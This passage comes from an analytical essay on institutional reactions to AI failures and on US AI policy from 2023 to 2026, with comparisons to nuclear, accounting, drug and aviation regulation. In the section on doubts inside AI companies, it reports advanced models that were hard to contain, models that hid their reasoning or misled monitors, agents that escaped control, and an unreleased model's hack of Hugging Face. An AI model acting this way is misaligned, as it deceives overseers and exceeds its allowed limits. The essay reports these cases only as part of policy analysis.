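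More crime can still be a legitimate reason to change the rule. If there are more shootings to solve, the same software may be more useful to the police even though it is no more accurate, so a council could accept a risk in 2022 that it had rejected in 2020. But the council did little to solve the original problem, which was that the police had hidden what they were doing. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council adopted safeguards two weeks after changing the rule, but did not require a judge to approve each search because judges had said they wanted more information before taking on the job.

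The privacy group EPIC reports that New Orleans police later used a private camera network to look for faces in live video, which the 2022 rules did not allow. The council then considered legalizing the practice. The police had again acted without the council's knowledge or permission, which suggests that the first ban addressed the right problem and that loosening it without an independent check was a mistake.

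### England replaces one error with another

Ofqual designed its algorithm to prevent grades from rising when teachers, instead of examiners, assessed students. Schools submitted an expected grade for every student and ranked the students within each grade. For most classes, the algorithm did not use the teachers' grades. It set the mix of grades from the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment, then gave them out in order of rank. If a school had produced no top grades in chemistry for years, the algorithm would probably give its best student a lower grade even if she deserved a top one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which benefited private schools.

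There were good reasons not to accept teachers' grades without adjustment. *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025) reports that some schools whose results normally ranged from A* (the highest grade) to E had submitted only A*s and As. In Ofqual's consultation, 89% of respondents had supported the aims of a statistical adjustment.

Students received their A-level results, which universities use for admission, on August 13. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* reports that the algorithm's grade matched the teacher's in 59% of cases and was lower in nearly all the rest. Four days later, the regulator announced its reversal in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020). Students would receive their teacher's grade, or keep the calculated one if it was higher.

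The public had good reason to lose trust. Ofqual did not publish the algorithm's full method until results day. The exam board Cambridge Assessment told the government that the algorithm had produced results such as a D in mathematics and an A in further mathematics, a harder course. But one of the most damaging complaints, that the algorithm was biased against poorer students, was doubtful. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, concluded in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that the perception of this bias was a key cause of the anger, although the exam regulators' analyses had found that gaps between groups did not widen.

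The teachers' grades used as a replacement had a different fault, as they raised results sharply. Vidal Rodeiro and Lim (2025) report in *Highlights from research on the progression of Key Stage 4 and 5* that the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 38.1% in 2020. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades introduced no substantial new bias, though they averaged about half a grade higher than in earlier years.

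Vidal Rodeiro and Lim also found that the 2020 students were not at a disadvantage in moving on to further study. This can't settle whether the reversal was right, because higher grades were unlikely to hold those students back, and any unfairness would have fallen on students from other years who competed with them for jobs and university places.

The reaction also spread beyond the faulty algorithm. When exams were canceled again in January 2021, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash, and thought its lessons were also relevant to AI. In the office's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021), its director general, Ed Humpherson, complained that public debate moved between "blind optimism" and "complete rejection". Dropping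 this algorithm was a correction, but rejecting algorithms in general because it failed would be closer to a swing in trust.

### When institutions held back

England's reversal was so abrupt partly because officials had put off a smaller change. On July 31 Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment warned that the algorithm would treat between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students at weaker schools unfairly, depending on the version used. The government decided to let those students appeal after receiving their grades. MacNamara called this a mistake and thought officials could have corrected many of the faults before results day, or moved the date.

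Ofqual had concluded in May that it couldn't correct unusual cases without being unfair to someone else. That may have been true of any general formula, but it didn't justify issuing the grades without checking them. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that there had been little human review of individual results, and that the regulators could have predicted the outcry over students whose grades fell far below their teachers' expectations. Checking a few thousand unusual cases in early August would probably have taken less time than reissuing a whole country's grades.

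Before the Cruise crash, the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over driverless taxis with the DMV, had also declined to intervene. In August 2023, it allowed the taxis to expand without limit in San Francisco, although the city had asked it to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The crash made the commission's decision look careless, but it isn't clear that the city's requirements would have prevented the crash, because few people would have thought to test what a car does when another driver throws a pedestrian under it.

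Restraint sometimes turns out well. When the DMV suspended Cruise, it could have stopped every driverless car in the state while it investigated. Instead it left the other permits in place, and Waymo, which was not implicated by the evidence against Cruise, kept operating. EU regulators outside Italy opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023 without interrupting the service. Their citizens still got most of the privacy changes that Italy had demanded, because OpenAI extended them across Europe. That outcome depended on Italy's regulator having acted, so it doesn't prove that all of them could safely have waited.

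### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in each, so they can't show how often institutions overreact. A school district that changed nothing in response to ChatGPT and had no trouble would have prompted no news articles, whereas New York's first block prompted more than 1,000, by Banks's count.

Uneven press coverage can make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 institutions hear about an AI failure: 900 keep using their system, 80 suspend it and stand by the decision, and 20 suspend it but later reverse the decision. If journalists report half of the reversals, one in 20 of the lasting suspensions and one in 300 of the decisions to carry on, the public hears of 10 reversals, 4 lasting suspensions and 3 decisions to carry on. Reversals then make up 59% of the reported cases but only 2% of all cases. Someone who looked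 only at the reported suspensions would conclude that institutions reverse 71% of them, when the true figure is 20%.

Well-known cases are also a biased sample of inaction, which gets attention when a disaster follows, as it did in England and San Francisco, but leaves almost nothing to report when it succeeds. A collection of such cases therefore makes bans look more foolish, and waiting more dangerous, than they usually are.

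A fairer sample would start from incidents instead of decisions. Researchers could take every failure of one kind from the AI Incident Database, list the institutions that were using the system, and record what each one did, if anything, over the next two years. The study would still miss unreported failures, and it would need the cooperation of many institutions that are reluctant to discuss them. But it could estimate how often a suspension follows an incident and how often it lasts.

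## Government policy on advanced AI from 2023 to 2026

Major national decisions about advanced AI are few and public, so press coverage distorts a list of them less than it distorts a list of school bans. Between 2023 and 2026 the US government began to oversee the most capable models, stopped, and then started to restore that oversight. A swing in trust could explain this sequence, but so could a change of president or an alarming new model.

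### From reporting duties to deregulation

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but it gave officials no power to stop a release.

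Two days later Britain opened the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. It committed governments to cooperate on research but placed no duties on developers.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at the next major AI summit, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement for different reasons. Britain complained that the text did too little about national security.

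The European Union mainly delayed its AI rules rather than changing them. The amendments to the AI Act gave employers that use AI to screen job applicants until December 2027, 16 months longer than before, to assign competent people to oversee the system. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the compliance deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) places these amendments in a "regulatory winter" but notes that Europe is still going ahead with its law.

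### An order postponed and signed twelve days later

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in widely used software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that plans for a new federal order followed.

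Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on May 21 in front of technology executives, but called off the event hours before. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had spoken to him since the previous night. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". According to Semafor, opponents of the order had allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff, while OpenAI supported it.

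Trump signed an order on June 2 after all, without a ceremony. The policy had changed little despite what looked like two reversals in twelve days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that had leaked on May 22. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The May draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR. The signed order also requires officials to consult the commerce secretary.

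The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose whether to let the government examine those models. The order rules out mandatory licensing, so officials who found a dangerous flaw could warn the developer but could not use the order to block the release.

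Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that it left too much to the NSA director and that the director could use it against companies in conflict with the government. Anthropic was then fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon contract.

### A voluntary accord and three federal bills

By August the administration had drafted another executive order, which would have created a self-regulatory body for developers, but then stalled on it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. That summer, AI agents escaped human control in a series of incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups cited these incidents in a letter to the Senate on September 16. They wrote that AI companies had "broken the public trust time and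 again" and asked the Senate to require safety standards and independent audits without weakening state laws.

The day before, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Congress was still far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

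The White House chose an agreement with the companies instead. On September 29, the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

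Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, which remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and complete control standards and board reviews in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Outside auditors could find faults that a company's own staff had missed or played down, but the company hires them, and no law requires it to act on their findings.

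Three bills before Congress in December would give the government more power than either the June order or the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
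|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Withhold the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and have companies limit how fast capabilities grow |

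The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Its weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

The FRONTIER Act shows how far the debate moved in half a year. In June its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill they introduced in July still aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's December version, like the other two bills, would leave stronger state laws in force.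 Obernolte has not formally joined it, and of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

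### Promises between governments

International agreements in late 2026 required less of developers. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts are the more useful commitment because a regulator that learns of a failure abroad can check whether the same model is in use at home. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

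On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The proposal therefore does not yet change what British regulators can require of developers.

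### Whether policy follows public trust

Changes in public trust, changes of party control, and news about AI's abilities or failures could each explain the American sequence.

| Change in US policy | Worry about AI around that time | Party control | News beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties, October 2023 | Up sharply (Pew) | Democratic president | ChatGPT and its successors |
| Duties revoked, January 2025 | Flat (Pew), lower than in 2023 (Gallup) | New Republican president | No incident that the White House cited |
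| Voluntary review, June 2026 | Flat (Pew), up (Gallup, Quinnipiac) | Unchanged | Claude Mythos |
| Voluntary accord, September 2026 | No new annual reading | Unchanged, with an election five weeks away | The summer's incidents |
| Three bills, December 2026 | No new annual reading | Democrats had won Congress | The summer's incidents |

Gallup and Pew polls show different trends in public trust in AI. Gallup's measure of worry fell between 2023 and 2025 and then rose, which is consistent with the government loosening its rules and later tightening them. Pew's measure has hardly changed since 2023, although federal policy changed direction twice. Neither poll can explain why Trump rejected an order in May and signed nearly the same text twelve days later. He also postponed the order although much of his political base favored regulating AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires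 convince Trump to back off AI executive order*.

In February, three months before Trump called off the signing of the executive order, 67% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. That result can't be a reaction to the scrapped order, although The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites it to suggest that the order was among the failures that had "registered with the public".

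Party control best explains the revocation, since it came within hours of the inauguration. It can't explain the turn back toward oversight in June and September 2026, which happened under the same president and congressional majorities. Some Republicans also moved toward oversight before the election. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". These Republicans may have been trying to satisfy voters, though, so the approaching election could already have influenced policy.

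News about AI accounts for the timing in 2026 better than the other two explanations. It accounts for less outside the United States, because Europe postponed its requirements for high-risk AI despite the news about Mythos. The comparison is imperfect, since those requirements mostly concern uses such as hiring, whereas Mythos raised fears of cyberattacks. No reassuring news about AI preceded the postponement in May either, and a few phone calls to one decision-maker explain it more simply than any of the three explanations.

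With only five changes to explain, a worthless theory can fit most of them by chance. If coin tosses determined a theory's predictions of whether each change would tighten or loosen the rules, it would have a 19% chance of getting at least four right. With three such theories, the chance that at least one would do so well is 46%. Overlapping causes make the problem worse. An incident can alarm the public, who can then elect different politicians. Policy can also change trust, as when Democrats lost confidence in federal regulation after Trump took office.

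In US federal policy, an election caused the largest reversal, and a new model probably prompted the return to oversight. Public worry may have widened the range of bills that politicians were willing to propose, but there is little evidence that it determined when the government acted. A better test of the effect of public worry would cover the many laws that American states and other countries passed or rejected in these years, since those governments were led by different parties but received the same news.

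### The case that voters chose these changes

A government that changes its AI policy after an election may be doing what voters asked, and the change doesn't require anyone to have misjudged an AI system. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and after winning the election, Trump repealed it on his first day in office. People who agree on how dangerous a model is can still disagree about how much risk to accept for faster growth or a lead over China, and elections exist to settle such disagreements.

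Biden had also created the reporting duties without a vote in Congress, so his successor had an equal right to remove them. A rule that elections could not change would be more stable, but the public could not correct it. The same reasoning supports the stronger bills of December. If the new Congress passes a licensing law in 2027, its supporters could point to an election in which both parties' candidates campaigned on AI and the Democrats won.

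This is a good defense of the 2025 revocation as a legitimate act, and it means that critics can't call a reversal irrational merely because it was abrupt. A legitimate decision can still rest on a wrong estimate of the danger, however. The defense also applies less well to the events of May 2026. Trump was entitled to take advice from anyone, but the executives who advised him were unelected and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Elections are also an imprecise way to choose AI policy. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes in 2026 outside some local contests, so Congress can't learn from the result whether voters want licenses, audits or neither.

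### What the reversals cost and what they corrected

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, too short to learn whether it worked. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. The voluntary system that replaced it was due by August 1, 2026, more than 18 months after the revocation. O'Brien reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

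The government kept some of its expertise in the testing institute it had set up after the 2023 order, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Leading developers were already submitting models to it voluntarily by May 2026, according to Axios. The new order nevertheless gave a leading role to the Treasury, and an industry source asked what the department knew about security flaws in AI. The signed version partly addressed this concern by adding the commerce secretary, whose department houses the center.

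The 2026 order also improved on Biden's by testing what a model can do. Biden's order identified powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is only a rough guide to danger because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The 2026 test covers only hacking, however, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The test is also classified, which makes it harder for outside researchers to notice such gaps.

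The most avoidable loss was the information from companies' test results. Trump could have kept the duty to report them, which didn't stop anyone from releasing a model, and rejected the rest of Biden's policy. Officials who had to judge Mythos in April 2026 would then have had two years of comparable results from several companies.

Europe's postponement is harder to judge. If the standards weren't ready, keeping the original deadline would have made companies spend money guessing what the law required. But people treated unfairly by high-risk systems must wait longer for the law's protection.

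### Doubts inside the AI companies

Employees of AI companies see evidence that voters and legislators lack. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many at both companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

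Two dozen sources are enough to show that a serious dispute exists, but not to estimate what share of the staff is worried. The most alarmed employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter, and others may have kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. According to Hashim and Irwin, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

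This loss of trust doesn't look like a swing. The employees were judging new models with new abilities and had seen worrying test results. Unreleased models had also caused real incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Social pressure doesn't easily explain the employees' worry, because leading figures at both companies have publicly expressed similar fears.

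Many of the employees distrust the models and also their executives, who they fear will choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the models are hard to control.

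Some critics outside the companies share the employees' suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft law Anthropic circulated to legislators was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. This is one commentator's reading of a leaked draft, but circulating a bill is an action, and so is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a press statement.

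Both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also exempt the models from rules that apply only at release. The June order counts the government's 30 days back from the date a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. A company that never released its strongest model could use it for years without triggering either requirement. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, because government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally.

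## Evidence from other technologies: are rules made after a shock worse?

Governments have changed AI policy so often since 2023 that few of their rules have lasted long enough to judge. But researchers have had years to measure the results of the rules that governments rewrote after disasters or scandals in nuclear power, company accounting, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

A rule made in alarm could be worse than one made calmly because it leads to more total harm, including harm from whatever people use instead. Suppose a country bans a medicine that kills ten patients a year, and the patients switch to one that kills 30. The ban prevents the ten deaths that worried people, but total deaths rise by 20 a year. A rule made in alarm could also cost more than another that protects people equally well. Early repeal is a weak sign that a rule was bad. Lawmakers may repeal a rule they regret once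 they have calmed down, but lobbying can also defeat a good rule. Bad rules can also last, as Kuran and Sunstein expect when an availability cascade produces a law.

### Germany closes its reactors

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power in the following weeks. Germany quickly took eight of its 17 reactors offline, and by May the government had decided to close those eight for good and the rest by 2022.

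In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of the reactor closures. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid. They then compared a scenario with the closures to one in which the reactors kept running. Because the closures were caused by politics rather than by changes in the German power market, their effects are easier to separate from other trends.

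Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because fossil fuel pollution raised people's risk of death. They conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, had released very large amounts of radiation. At that rate, ten reactors have about a 0.13% chance of such an accident each year. To justify spending €3 billion a year on avoiding it, the accident would have to cost about €2.25 trillion, or roughly what the German economy produced in ten months. To justify €8 billion a year, it would have to cost €6 trillion. Two accidents are too few to estimate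 the rate precisely, and the true rate could be three and a half times as high. Even then, the accident would have to cost more than €600 billion to justify spending €3 billion a year.

The size of the estimate depends heavily on data and assumptions. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at $12 billion a year in a 2020 working paper that used data up to 2017. Deschenes (2022) acknowledges in *Out of phase* that the benefits of closing reactors, such as less waste to store, are hard to measure.

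A more serious objection is that an earlier German government had already negotiated a plan, around 2000, to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government, which took office in 2009, postponed the last closure into the 2030s, then returned to a version of the original plan after Fukushima. So the alarm largely restored a policy that Germany had adopted without a recent disaster. Some of the older reactors would have closed during the 2010s under that plan anyway. The billions are the cost of closing reactors early, whatever the reason, and only part of that cost is due to the alarm.

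Germans still supported the phase-out after the alarm had passed, with 81% in favor in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people may not know how much harm it does, because they can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis. The phase-out probably increased total harm, yet there is no sign that it will be repealed early.

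### Japan's cold winters

Japan also shut down its reactors after the accident and burned more imported fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), whose work Jarvis and colleagues cite, found that electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, by as much as 38%, so the researchers could compare places where heating had become much more expensive with places where it had not.

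Higher electricity prices caused an estimated 1,280 or more extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths that earlier work attributed to the evacuation around Fukushima. The difference is too small to show which toll was larger, but the cities held only about 28% of Japan's population, so the national toll of higher prices was probably greater.

The comparison also doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the benefit of the shutdown was a lower risk of another accident. That risk was hard to judge in 2011, when Japan had just discovered that a plant on its coast could not withstand a tsunami. Pausing similar plants for inspection was reasonable. The case against keeping nearly all of them closed for years is stronger, particularly since the government could have reduced the resulting deaths by helping people pay for heating.

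### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large American companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created a board to oversee auditors and gave independent directors control over hiring them. Its most disputed part, section 404, made most public companies pay an auditor to assess their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent theft and false accounts.

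The legal scholar Roberta Romano became the law's best-known critic. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) argued that its rules on how companies govern themselves were ill-conceived, that research had already shown this, and that Congress passed them anyway for political reasons. For example, the law required the committees that oversee a company's audits to consist entirely of independent directors. In a shorter version of the paper, Romano reported that none of the studies of such committees had found a relation between their independence and company performance.

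Company performance is an imperfect test of this rule, because the rule was mainly meant to keep accounts honest, and a company with honest accounts can still have poor profits. But Romano's complaint about the process is harder to dismiss, since lawmakers who want to punish a scandal quickly have little reason to read the research first.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the law's effects. The costs were high at first. Fortune 1000 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in its first year. Small companies paid more relative to their size. One study compared companies just above and just below the rule's size threshold and found that complying raised audit fees by 86%.

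The original version of section 404 cost companies more than it needed to. In 2007 the new board let auditors concentrate on the most important risks and drop some elaborate procedures. Most companies in a government survey said the changes cut their costs by at least 25% a year, and another study found that audit fees began to match each client's risk of fraud more closely. Congress had given the board the power to make such corrections, which is evidence that lawmakers acting in haste can still leave room to fix their mistakes.

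Financial reporting improved as well. Auditors uncovered 6% of detected frauds before the law and 24% afterward. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. The law may not have caused all of this improvement, because investors and directors would probably have become more careful after Enron anyway.

The same problem affects complaints about the law. Critics blamed it for a fall in investment by American companies, but the fall had begun by 1999 and also occurred at companies too small for section 404 to cover. Almost every large company had to obey the law, so researchers had no comparable group to show what would have happened without it. *Criticizing the Critics* (Brown, 2006) defended the law but acknowledged that definitive data on its costs and benefits did not yet exist. Eight years later, Coates and Srinivasan concluded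 that it was still impossible to tell from the research whether the law had done more good than harm.

In a survey from 2008 and 2009, 19% of companies saw a net benefit from section 404 in their last completed year, and another 20% thought costs and benefits were about equal. Those figures may understate the benefit to society, because companies pay for the audits while much of the gain from honest accounts goes to investors.

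Congress permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's assessment in 2010, but otherwise the law survived almost intact for its first ten years. Researchers have not shown that the law itself was bad, though Romano may be right that Congress legislated badly.

### A drug law that needed a disaster

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that cured many bacterial infections. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), 105 patients died. Many were children. The law at the time did not require the company to test the product for toxicity. In June 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act, which made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold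 it.

The case seems to fit what Carpenter and Sin (2007) call the tragedy narrative in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, in which a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes politicians to regulate. But the bill had already languished in Congress for five years, according to *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration. Committees had held hearings on it in 1933, 1934 and 1935. Officials had assembled an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors, and women's groups had campaigned for the bill.

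All this work had brought the bill close to passing. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that supporters and opponents had resolved most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had stalled. The deaths got the bill moving again, and the outcry over them led Congress to strengthen its rules on drugs.

More than 20 years after the 1938 law passed, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, relied on it to refuse approval for thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. Congress had passed the law because of one poisonous solvent, but it also protected Americans from a different danger that nobody had foreseen. Testing drugs before sale can also do harm that is easy to overlook, since patients may suffer while they wait for a useful drug. But the old system let companies sell untested poisons, so it is hard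 to argue that Congress should have waited for a calmer moment.

According to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), it is difficult to know how long the 1938 law would have taken without public support, or whether Congress would have passed it at all.

### Shocks that lead to different rules, or none

A shock doesn't determine which rule follows. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a collection of ten case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses that ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to stricter standards and reorganized agencies. The same accident can also have different effects in different countries. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors while France kept relying on nuclear power. Germany's strong anti-nuclear movement went back to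 the 1970s, so closing reactors was already a familiar policy there.

In their concluding chapter, Balleisen and colleagues note that some crises produce no significant rules, and suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricane Katrina as possible examples. Conversely, no crisis preceded the program Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. The program let power companies trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide, and it cut emissions at a much lower cost than forecasters had expected. Good rules can therefore pass without a disaster, though it helps if the damage is already visible and there is a cheap remedy.

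### Confidence and the Boeing 737 MAX

Making rules in calm periods also has dangers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft makers' employees to do some of its certification work. By the summer of 2018, only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than nine years. That October, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. Later that month, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

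In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software Boeing had added to the aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure.

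The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an inquiry by regulators from several countries, found that the FAA had received information about the software in fragments. Different people there knew different parts of the design, so nobody could easily see how dangerous the whole system was. Delegation had saved the FAA work but made it harder for officials to recognize what they needed to check themselves.

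Another official review, by a committee the transportation secretary had appointed, was more favorable. In January 2020 it judged the delegation system effective and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. The long safety record supports the first claim in general but is less reassuring about the MAX, because a system can work well for familiar designs and still miss a new hazard that the manufacturer plays down.

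Confidence was only one reason for the weak oversight. The FAA estimated that it would need about 10,000 more employees to do all the delegated work itself, and Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus. Overconfidence is easier to see in what happened after the first crash. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It had already warned pilots and told them how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash killed 157 people three months after the analysis.

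The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, after the main American inquiries had reported. It restricted the delegation of certification for critical design features and gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf. Congress made these rules after a shock, but lawmakers had taken 21 months to find out what went wrong.

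### The rule that nobody observes

When a government makes a rule in alarm, researchers can't observe the rule it would have made calmly. To learn whether alarm makes rules worse, they instead compare decisions made in different fields, countries and decades.

| Decision | Circumstances | Evidence on its effects | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
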